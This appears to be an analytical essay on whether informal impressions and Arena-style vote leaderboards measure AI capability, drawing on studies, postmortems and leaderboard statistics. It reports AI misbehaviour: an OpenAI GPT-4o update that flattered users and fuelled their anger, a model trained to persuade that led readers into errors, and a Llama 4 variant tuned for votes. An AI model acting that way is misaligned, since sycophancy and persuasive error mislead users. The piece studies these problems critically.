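Suppose 80% of right answers come with a full set of references, and 40% of wrong ones do. Seeing the references then doubles the odds that an answer is right. But if a model attaches references to every answer, seeing them doesn't change the odds, even though they look the same as before.

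Fluency is now a weak sign of accuracy, because language models write well-organized prose whether or not they have the facts right. Confidence may be becoming a weak sign too. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Steyvers and colleagues in which users trusted an answer more when it included phrases such as "I am sure". Users also trusted longer answers more, even when they were less accurate.

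### Dense answers and long lists of references

Oliveira and colleagues had three academics evaluate answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Medium 3 without knowing which model wrote which. Two analysts evaluated the same answers, then reviewed the academics' scores and comments. The 23 prompts covered news events, everyday problems such as delayed buses, and things that don't exist.

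The evaluators tended to reward dense answers and many references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. One evaluator marked down a clear and complete answer for being too brief. When a prompt asked which public health problem had marred the 2024 Olympics, an evaluator complained that the answer named only one. They rarely objected to irrelevant additions. Mistral's model, asked to plan a trip to Japan in mid-May, recommended three cherry blossom festivals and mentioned only at the end that the blossoms would probably be over.

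In the last round, the evaluators only had to report errors. One prompt asked about changes in a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly replied that the charter doesn't exist, then listed changes anyway. None of the evaluators objected.

A detailed scoring form didn't solve the problem. The first round had separate questions about correctness, depth, relevance and bias, but evaluators mixed them up, for example by commenting on an answer's depth when asked about its correctness. The analysts concluded that evaluators were scoring by overall feeling. Those feelings also differed from person to person. On a question about a travel schedule, the three evaluators gave the lowest, middle and highest possible scores for relevance.

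This is a close reading of a few people's judgements, so it doesn't show how common such judgements are. Evaluators also sometimes gave poor marks to correct answers with credible sources, so references didn't always persuade them. Everyone reported being overwhelmed by the amount of checking, which probably made them rely more on appearances, though users in a hurry are in a similar position. The main weakness is that the long and short answers also differed in content. To isolate the effect of presentation, researchers have to keep the content the same.

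### Changing the presentation but not the content

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting were likely to be in both.

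In one example, the plain version says that exercise benefits "include better heart health, stronger bones, and improved mood". The list version numbers the same three benefits. The flattering version of another answer tells the user they are absolutely right to ask about exercise.

For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, with ties allowed, and the majority decided. The team also gave the pairs to AI models, including reward models, which score answers during chatbot training.

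AI models picked the list version 89.5% of the time, and people seem to have preferred it about as strongly, even though it contained nothing new. People chose the flattering version only about half the time, while the chatbots that served as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning people's votes averaged −0.12, so people leaned slightly against these features overall.

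The result supports the fourth premise for layout, but gives little support to the idea that people fall for any padding or flattery. It also suggests that longer answers may do well on Arena because an answer that is naturally longer often contains more information. Bharadwaj and colleagues' long versions mostly added words.

Vibe checks may be more vulnerable than this experiment suggests. The raters saw both versions side by side, which makes padding obvious. Someone reading a single answer has no shorter version to compare it with. For four of the five features, the raters had also passed a test for this kind of work and had to justify every choice in writing. But the rewritten answers exaggerated these features, and people might respond differently to a model that flatters them more subtly or over a long conversation.

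Even a mild preference for a style can outweigh a small difference in accuracy. Fradkin and colleagues' statistical model of Arena votes adds the effects of accuracy and length together. Under this model, an answer scoring 7 for accuracy would beat one scoring 10 about 53% of the time if the less accurate answer were one standard deviation longer.

### Does a better personality make a model feel smarter?

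Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, argues that developers can easily make a model feel smarter by giving it a more appealing personality. He guesses that this explains most of the affection for an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and he thinks an update to GPT-4o had the same effect. He also describes being fooled himself by summaries from Deep Research, an AI tool that writes research reports. They at first struck him as dense with information and intelligent, but he later decided that most of them were poor underneath, and the impression wore off.

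Another researcher agreed that a model which sounds smart could fool him, but pointed to his own work with Claude 4. He gave it notes for a mathematical proof, and it produced several correct formulas that earlier models hadn't managed, which a better personality couldn't explain. He thought people who try every new model on the same serious task are much harder to fool. Ruthenis replied that he had meant immediate impressions based on how a model talks, not careful investigations, so the two largely agree.

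Neither anecdote shows how much of a model's reputation comes from its personality. A model's popularity wouldn't show it either, because new versions often change in both personality and ability. In the best test, researchers would give one model two sets of instructions, one for a warm and engaging manner and the other for a flat one. They would confirm that both versions did equally well on tasks with known answers, then have each participant talk to one version and predict how many hard questions it would get right.

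If people expected more correct answers from the warm version, that would be good evidence for Ruthenis's claim. If they enjoyed talking to it more but made the same predictions, that would count against the claim. Repeating the question after several weeks would show whether the effect wears off, as it did for him.

The existing experiments measure something slightly different. Surge AI's blind comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5, for instance, measured which personality people preferred, and people can like a model without overrating it. Bharadwaj and colleagues' result on flattery is mild evidence against a crude version of the claim that flattery makes a model seem smarter, since raters who saw through obvious flattery probably wouldn't have mistaken it for intelligence. But they judged single answers and never had to say which model was smarter.

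### Judging with and without the name

People often know which model they are judging and what others think of it. VentureBeat reports that after the backlash against GPT-5 in August 2025, an anonymous developer built a website where visitors could compare it blind with GPT-4o. They chose between two answers in each of 5, 10 or 20 rounds, then learned which model they had picked more often.

Among people who posted their results on social media, a slight majority preferred GPT-5. The site can't show whether the complaints were about the model's reputation or its answers.

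The results come only from people who chose to post them, and people may be more likely to share surprising ones. A test of 5 to 20 rounds is also too short to show reliably which model a visitor prefers, unless the preference is strong. The site had no comparison group that voted with the names visible, so nobody knows whether hiding the names changed any votes.

The developer also used a version of GPT-5 that doesn't reason before answering, and told both models to write short answers without formatting, because otherwise it would be too easy to tell them apart. This hid the models' identities better, but it may also have removed some of what people liked about GPT-4o. If a visitor who had complained about GPT-5 picked it on the site, the reason could be that the names were hidden or that GPT-4o had lost some of its usual style.

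A better experiment would show everyone the same answers. Some people would see the correct names, some would see no names and some would see the names swapped. The effect of the name would then be:

Name effect = P(picks the answer when it has the name) − P(picks the same answer without the name)

Two experiments tested how authorship labels affect AI models acting as judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude evaluated texts with no label, the true author's name or a false one. Falsely labeling a text as the judge's own work raised its informativeness score by 8–10 percentage points. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) found a far smaller effect. Models rated an answer's reliability only about 0.1 points higher on a 1–7 scale when the prompt attributed the answer to them rather than to another assistant.

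These results show that a name can change a language model's verdict on identical text, but not how much it changes people's verdicts. People have no reason to favor ChatGPT's answers as their own work, but they may favor them because they pay for ChatGPT or have read good reviews of it. *Labels, Sources and Routes* treats a model's rating of a wrong answer as separate from its willingness to correct it. Likewise, someone who gives a famous model a generous review might still check its work before relying on it.

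People can also guess where a text came from. In *When AI Gives Advice*, raters marked AI-written replies as AI-generated far more often than human ones, and GPT-4o's more often than GPT-5's, though they wrongly flagged about one in five human replies. They still rated the AI advice above the human advice, so suspecting that a machine had written something didn't stop them from liking it. Other raters might react differently to a name they distrust.

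### The placebo effect of AI

A placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient that makes some patients feel better because they expect it to. Researchers can test for a similar effect by telling people that an AI system is helping them when it isn't.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), researchers gave users different descriptions of a system, including that it adapted to signals from the user's body. The description changed how well people expected to perform, and using the system lowered those expectations only slightly. Afterwards, people still believed that it had improved their performance. The researchers found no effect on actual performance, although that doesn't rule out a small one. Giving people a chance to check whether the system worked didn't change their expectations.

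A later study, *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), tried to remove the effect by describing a sham AI system negatively. People still expected to do better with it, and still thought so after using it.

These experiments are better evidence than the voting site because researchers controlled what people believed, and a sham system has no real ability to explain the difference. But they compared having AI with not having it. Someone who expects equally great things of two AI models will overrate both, and may still rank them correctly. Expectations distort a ranking only when they differ between the models, for example when one has just launched to enthusiasm and the other is last year's model. If people expect AI to help even after hearing bad things about it, a model's reputation may matter less than the fact that it is AI. Comparing two sham systems, one with a famous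 name and one without, would test this directly.

### Developers who felt faster than they were

A placebo experiment is short and uses an unfamiliar system. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that even people who rely on AI for their own work can be badly wrong about whether it helps.

The METR team recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on large software projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

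The effect of AI was:

Change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

A negative number means that AI saved time. The team adjusted the estimate for the difficulty of the tasks and compared it with what people believed:

| Estimate | Change in time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
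| Programmers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

A task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken 119 with it, but the programmers thought it took 80. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Even if the true figure were 2%, the programmers' estimate would have been 22 percentage points too favorable.

The trial compares two kinds of self-report, the programmers' records of the time they spent on each task and their general impressions at the end. The records are more trustworthy because they cover single tasks and the programmers recorded their screens for much of the work. The 16 programmers could all be wrong in the same direction because nobody does the same task twice, so a programmer who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it.

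The trial weakens one defense of vibe checks, that serious use on familiar work corrects first impressions. The participants knew their projects extremely well and were still wrong about how much their tools had helped. But the trial didn't compare two AI models, and an error that applied equally to every model wouldn't change their ranking. Also, only 44% of the participants had used Cursor before, and inexperience with it may have contributed to the slowdown.

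### METR's results in 2026

The 19% slowdown applies to early-2025 tools in one demanding setting and is no longer a good estimate of how AI affects programmers' speed. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust the second trial's results either.

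The raw figures now suggest a speedup. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 18% among returning programmers and by 4% among new ones. The confidence intervals for the change in time run from −38% to +9% and from −15% to +9%, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were missing from the trial. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

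Expectations therefore affected the measurement. The programmers with the highest opinion of AI were the least willing to risk being randomly assigned to work without it, so the trial couldn't test whether they were right. Their refusal is some evidence that AI helps them, since people don't usually turn down paid work to keep a useless tool. But the programmers in the first trial also believed, wrongly, that AI was speeding them up.

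Surveys can reach people who would refuse a trial, but they rely on those people's impressions. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Both could be true, since a researcher might spend an hour using AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but isn't very important.

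METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have been more accurate because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have relied too heavily on it. METR leans towards the first explanation. It also looked at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two had public work METR could examine, and it was confident both had exaggerated.

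A newer experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compares two strong models by what people accomplish with them, without relying on participants' opinions of how much the models help. Researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and everyone had eight hours of working time to make the same program for training a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, so the figure may not apply to other work.

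### When presentation is part of quality

An obvious objection is that people have to read an answer to use it. If one model explains a tax rule clearly and another buries it in a long paragraph, preferring the first isn't bias. Someone may even make fewer mistakes with the clearer answer than with a slightly more accurate one that they misunderstand.

The objection is correct for presentation that helps people do something, such as understand an explanation, find a fact, follow instructions or spot a mistake. It fails for presentation that only makes them more willing to agree. The same feature can do either:

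| Feature | Helps when | Only persuades when |
|---|---|---|
| Lists and tables | The reader has to follow steps or compare options | They make a few loose points look like an organized case |
| Length | The extra text answers a question the reader would have had next | It repeats itself or wanders off the question |
| References | They exist, support the claim and are easy to check | The reader counts them without opening any |
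| Confidence | The model is right more often when it sounds sure | It sounds equally sure of everything |

Asking people which version they like doesn't show whether its layout helps them judge the answer or only makes the answer more persuasive. A better test gives each person one version and measures what they can do afterwards. For instance, half the answers could contain an error, and readers would have to decide which ones to trust. A helpful layout would raise their accuracy by making right answers easier to confirm and wrong ones easier to reject. When Wen and colleagues trained a model to argue persuasively, however, its readers made more errors than before.

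The strong preference for lists in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment is hard to interpret because the team recorded which version people preferred, not whether they learned more from it. Numbering three short benefits of exercise probably doesn't help anyone understand them, but numbering twelve steps for repairing a bicycle would.

Layout is also a weak reason to call one model more capable than another, because it is easy to change. A user who prefers lists can ask for them, but asking won't make a model know more tax law. But many people never change how a model writes, so its default style affects what they get out of it. And working out what a particular reader needs explained is a real ability that a request for bullet points won't supply.

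## Whether pooling thousands of votes solves the problem

Someone who compares a few answers may be unlucky, favor a famous name or have unusual tastes. Errors like these might cancel out in a large crowd. By 22 November 2026, users had cast 9,241,799 votes on the 427 models in Arena's main text ranking (Arena, 2026). With that many votes, the ranking can detect much smaller differences between models than any vibe check could. But how well it reflects capability depends on which errors the voters share.

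### From votes to ratings

Arena can't rank models by their share of wins, because a model could do well just by facing weak opponents. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests. Each AI model gets a rating, θ, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

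This is the same curve as in the Rasch model, with an opponent in place of a task. A computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. The ratings also predict results between models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the ratings predict that A will beat C 69% of the time. Other formulas exist, and the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that four ranking methods can give different results on the same votes.

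Arenas usually multiply θ by about 174 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10), which puts the ratings on the Elo scale. The formula for a chess player's expected score then also gives a model's win rate:

| Rating gap | Win rate of the higher-rated model | Direct comparisons needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 51% | about 19,000 |
| 21 points | 53% | about 2,200 |
| 34 points | 55% | about 820 |
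| 49 points | 57% | about 400 |
| 222 points | 78% | about 22 |

In the November ranking, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 more than Gemini 4 Argon. The top 15 models were within 34 points of each other, so voters would prefer the first to the fifteenth only about 55% of the time. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model from IBM, was 222 points behind the leader and would still win more than one in five comparisons against it.

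A rating's margin of error is roughly 680 divided by the square root of the number of votes, if the opponents are evenly matched. This fits a version of the table that Arena published in November, where a model with 4,273 votes had a margin of ±10 points and one with 20,779 votes had a margin of ±5. Arena also gives each model a rank spread, the range from the best to the worst rank that the margins of error allow. The fourth-place model in that table could have ranked anywhere from third to tenth.

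### What more votes can and can't fix

Pooling votes averages out errors that point in different directions, such as one voter's odd taste, an unusually bad answer from a good model, or a prompt that happens to suit one model. Blind voting keeps a model's name from influencing voters, though regular users may still recognize its style.

Tastes that voters share don't cancel out when votes are pooled. Suppose two models are equally capable, but one lays out its answers in a way that wins it 53% of the votes. Nobody would notice this advantage after five votes, but after 10,000 the model's lead would be six times the standard error, and it would look like the clear winner.

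The same is true of errors that most voters miss. If each voter independently has a 51% chance of picking the more accurate model, a majority of 10,000 voters will be right about 98% of the time, but if that chance is 49%, the majority will be wrong about as often. Mathematicians call this Condorcet's jury theorem. Pooling votes therefore doesn't protect against the kind of persuasive error that fooled most of Wen and colleagues' readers.

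Easy prompts also hide differences between models, however many people vote. If a model wins 75% of comparisons against another on one prompt in five, and 50% on the rest because both answers are good, its overall win rate is 55%. A gap of 191 Elo points on the hard prompts then shrinks to 35 in the ranking, and more votes would only make the estimate of 35 more precise.

Operators can correct a shared bias if they know how to measure it. In May 2026, LMArena began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into comparisons partway through. These voters favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. The site added a term for each bias to its Bradley–Terry model. It can't add one for factual mistakes unless someone first checks the facts.

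Surge AI checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer included a made-up quote from Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI's disagreement doesn't prove that the voters were wrong, especially on questions of taste, and the company has a commercial interest in the finding. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that the more accurate answer wins about 58% of the time, which suggests that votes are weak evidence of accuracy but better than chance.

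### The Compar:IA study

Style control tries to remove one shared taste from a ranking. Goedecke says Arena introduced it in 2024 because GPT-4o mini was ranking above Claude models that were clearly better. The method adds differences in presentation to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …)))

Each Δ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as the amount of bold text, and each γ is the estimated effect of that feature on the vote. The ratings then reflect the part of the votes that the measured features don't explain.

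Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tested this on Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. They used 137,293 French-language votes that picked a winner, covering 116 models, and reconstructed the text that each voter could see at the time. One model of the votes adjusted only for formatting. A joint model also adjusted for length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival:

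| Feature | Formatting model | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +6.6% | +1.7% (could be chance) |
| Emoji | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +0.8% (could be chance) | +2.4% |
| Length | not included | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | not included | +16.8% |

Odds that are 19% higher turn an even contest into a 54% win rate, which is worth about 30 rating points. The 11% increase in the joint model is worth about 18 points. The estimate falls because long answers also tend to contain more bold text, so readers can't tell from the votes how much each contributes. Both figures are associations, not effects, because an answer with more bold text may also have been better in ways nobody measured.

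In the joint model, bold text raised the odds by 15.8% when people voted after one exchange, but by only 3.1% when they voted after several. Voters who had seen more of a model may have relied less on its layout, but people also choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

The full adjustment for style moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from third to 24th.

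To find out whether the new order was a better guide to capability, Zilinskas and colleagues compared it with benchmarks that don't use votes. The broadest was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders are identical, and 0 that they are unrelated:

| Benchmark | Models in common | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Fully adjusted |
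|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

A correlation of 0.72 is substantial, and it shows that votes reflect capability as well as taste over a wide range of models. Style control, which adjusts for formatting, slightly lowered the votes' agreement with all seven benchmarks in the study, though each change was small enough to be chance. The results are therefore no evidence that the adjustment helps, and only weak evidence that it hurts.

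If more capable models also organize their answers better, adjusting for style removes some of the evidence of capability too. Models that used more formatting did tend to have higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. No adjustment can supply information that the votes never contained, such as an error that voters missed.

The comparison with Epoch's index also left out the most striking cases, GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium. On the live site in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side, so that readers can see how much a model's position depends on its style.

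### Why a wide range says little about the top few

The correlation of 0.72 comes from models of very different strength. Among the strongest models, capability varies much less, while tastes in layout and tone can affect the ratings as much as before. If u is the spread of capability among the top models divided by the spread among all of them, the correlation, r, falls to:

r_top = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

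With a correlation of 0.72 between ratings and capability across the whole range of models, and one fifth of the spread in capability among the top models, the correlation at the top is only about 0.2. If capability and ratings both follow bell curves, the higher-rated of two models picked at random from the whole range is the more capable one 76% of the time. For two of the top models, this is true 57% of the time. The correlation would fall less if the leading companies' models had all come to write in similar ways, because style, like capability, would then vary less among them.

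Arena's ranking in November 2026 fits this pattern. It put the original GPT-4 in 307th place and a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 346th, far below the current models, as any capability test would. Its ranking of the top models agreed much less with capability tests. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two leaders of Epoch's index, was eighth, a point behind the older Claude Opus 4.6. No OpenAI model was in the top 15, although GPT-6 Astra had come third on Vals AI's index of professional tasks in October. Arena's voters judge which model is best at everyday chat, so these results don't show that they were wrong.

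### How few votes can decide first place

When the top models are nearly tied, very few votes can decide which one ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In an older set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing only two put one preview version of GPT-4 ahead of another.

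In both votes, the second-placed model had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such votes count heavily because a vote affects a rating in proportion to how surprising the result is. A loss to an equal opponent has a weight of 0.5, while a loss in a contest the model should win 95% of the time has a weight of 0.95.

| Ranking | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share of the total |
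|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Arena, images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena, web search | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |

MT-bench's rankings were much more robust. Huang and colleagues think this is because experts judged the answers to 80 carefully designed questions. But MT-bench also included only six models, so the top models' scores were probably further apart. The comparison can't separate these two explanations.

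Removing the two most influential votes is a harsh test, since losing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. Basketball ratings were fragile too. The result mostly shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were tied, so a user would lose little by picking either. But such a lead also gives a company little basis for advertising its model as first.

### The version of Llama 4 tuned for Arena

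Companies gain from a high rank, so some train their models to win votes. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena, but Meta released a different version to the public. According to Goedecke, Meta seemed to have tuned the Arena version to write very long answers full of emojis, and the released version ranked only 32nd.

In an example from Surge AI, someone asked the tuned version what time it was. It replied with bulleted options, bold text and emojis, but didn't answer. A chatbot without a clock can say in one sentence that it can't tell the time.

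In a statement that Willison quotes, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference". Arena then changed its policies. The two versions may also have differed in ability, so style may not explain the whole 30-place drop. Still, the episode shows that a company can publish a high rating for a model that its customers can't use.

### "The Leaderboard Illusion" and Arena's reply

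*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had also tested 27 private models on Arena in the weeks before Llama 4 came out. A company could test several variants, release the one with the best score and leave the other scores unpublished. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competing AI company, and their own experience of submitting models prompted the study.

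Picking the highest of many scores inflates the result even if all the models are identical. With 3,000 votes each, identical models would typically get ratings about 6 points away from their true value. The highest of 27 such ratings would be about 13 points too high on average. In the November 2026 ranking, 13 points would have lifted the model in tenth place to third.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

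Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can choose between two scores can still keep the higher one. Arena's better argument is that new users keep voting after a model's release, which brings an inflated rating back to its true value. The site estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as more votes arrive.

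The researchers' simulations produced much larger gains. Their paper reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 for 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the size of the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It also promised that if a company had tested more than 10 models at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

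New votes remove only the part of the gain that comes from luck. If voters really like one variant better, it will keep its lead. Arena considers this a benefit because the site helps companies find their best models, which is reasonable if "best" means most popular. But a company that picks the favorite of 27 variants may be selecting for charm or layout, which would make the rating a weaker measure of capability than it would be for a model chosen in some other way. Willison adds that the unpublished scores would have helped the public judge how well each company was doing.

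Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, which they could use for training. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the gain might not carry over to human votes. It also said it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

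Cheating is also possible. Huang and colleagues cite research finding that a few hundred rigged votes out of 1.7 million could significantly change the top ranks. Goedecke notes that the answers come from the companies' own servers, so a company could easily recognize its model's answers and have automated accounts vote for them. He has no evidence that any company does this.

### Rankings based on hard and expert prompts

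If easy prompts hide differences between models, one remedy is to count only the votes on difficult prompts. Li, Chiang and Dunlap announced such a ranking in May 2024 in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*. A stricter ranking for expert prompts followed in November 2025.

LMArena's expert ranking could separate models that otherwise looked equal. In December 2025, the site reported that Grok 4.1 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 1,465 to 1,460 on general prompts, while Opus led by 1,545 to 1,440 on expert prompts. Detecting a 5-point gap would take nearly 40,000 direct comparisons, but detecting a 105-point gap takes only about 90. The site had estimated that 5.5% of prompts are expert ones, so collecting 90 expert comparisons would take fewer than 2,000 prompts in total.

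LMArena chose this pair as an illustration, and Opus 4.5 had gained more from expert prompts than any of the other 138 models. The wider pattern somewhat supports the idea that expert votes track capability more closely. Models that reason before answering typically gained 15 points on expert prompts, while the others typically lost 9. Versions of GPT-4o, which many users loved for its warmth, lost between 18 and 39. But the version of Opus 4.5 that didn't reason gained more than the one that did, which is hard to explain by capability alone. Experts also have tastes, and someone who writes a difficult prompt can't necessarily check the answer.

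By November 2026, the hard-prompt ranking no longer separated the leaders much. It contained 4,463,398 votes, almost half of the total. Arena (2026) gives Gemini 4 Carbon 1,547 points and Gemini 4 Argon 1,545, a smaller gap than in the main ranking. Both rankings had the same top five models in the same order. Either many of the hard prompts had also become too easy, or voters liked the models' answers to them about equally.

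Stricter filters leave fewer votes. In a ranking that Arena limited to hard prompts in English, the leader had only 1,022 votes and a margin of error of ±19 points, and its true rank could have been anywhere from first to 13th.

Arena has also started to measure things other than votes. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models partly by what happens while they work, such as whether users download the files or have to correct the model. These measures can go wrong too. According to LMArena, the score for following corrections counted at first only how often a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. The site changed the formula in September.

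## What informal impressions catch that formal tests miss

A formal test measures only what its designers chose to measure. People who use a model can notice that it flatters them, forgets what it was doing or keeps mentioning goblins, even if nobody has written a test for these behaviors. This is the best defense of vibe checks, and AI companies' accounts of their own mistakes support it.

### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

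On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o that was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

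OpenAI had reviewed the update in four ways before releasing it. Automated tests covered skills such as mathematics and programming, as well as chat and personality. Safety tests checked mostly for harm that a malicious user could cause. Experienced model designers talked to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls a vibe check. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users who had the old version.

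OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but none of the tests tracked sycophancy. Some of the designers said the model "felt" slightly off, although they did not name sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) thinks the company's biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the A/B test override these informal impressions.

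But the A/B test also collected impressions, since it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences. In this episode, then, a few designers were uneasy about the model while many ordinary users approved of it. The designers knew that OpenAI's written standards for model behavior explicitly discourage sycophancy, while the users only had to show whether they liked the answers. A larger A/B test would probably have confirmed that users liked them. OpenAI had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and believes this helped to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

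The weight that the designers' unease deserved depends on how often they feel uneasy about sound updates, which OpenAI doesn't report. Suppose that 10 updates in 100 have a serious fault that the formal tests miss, and that designers sense something wrong with 7 of those 10 and with 18 of the 90 sound ones. Only 7 of their 25 warnings, or 28%, would then be correct. That is enough to justify a few more days of testing, but not to conclude that an update is bad.

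OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases when qualitative signals point to behavior problems, even if A/B tests look good. With the numbers above, this policy would delay 18 sound updates to catch 7 faulty ones. That is worthwhile if a delay does little harm and a faulty release can hurt people who rely on ChatGPT for personal advice.

### Faults that Claude's users noticed

In August 2025, a number of people complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, confirms that three faults in its infrastructure had degraded them:

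- Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs.
- A configuration error occasionally made very unlikely words probable, so a Thai greeting could appear in the middle of an English answer.
- A shortcut for finding the most probable next words sometimes dropped the most probable one. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

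Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the evaluations were noisy. The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, so even if all of those requests had failed, the model's benchmark score would have fallen by less than one percentage point. On a 500-question test where a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, luck alone typically moves the score about 1.8 points above or below its average. Anthropic was also not running its quality evaluations continuously on the systems that served customers, so a test could miss a fault in how those systems directed requests.

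For some users, however, the decline was large. Once the system sent a request to the wrong server, it was likely to send that person's follow-up messages there too, so one user could get poor answers for a whole conversation while another saw nothing unusual. A change on 29 August made the fault much more common, and at the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

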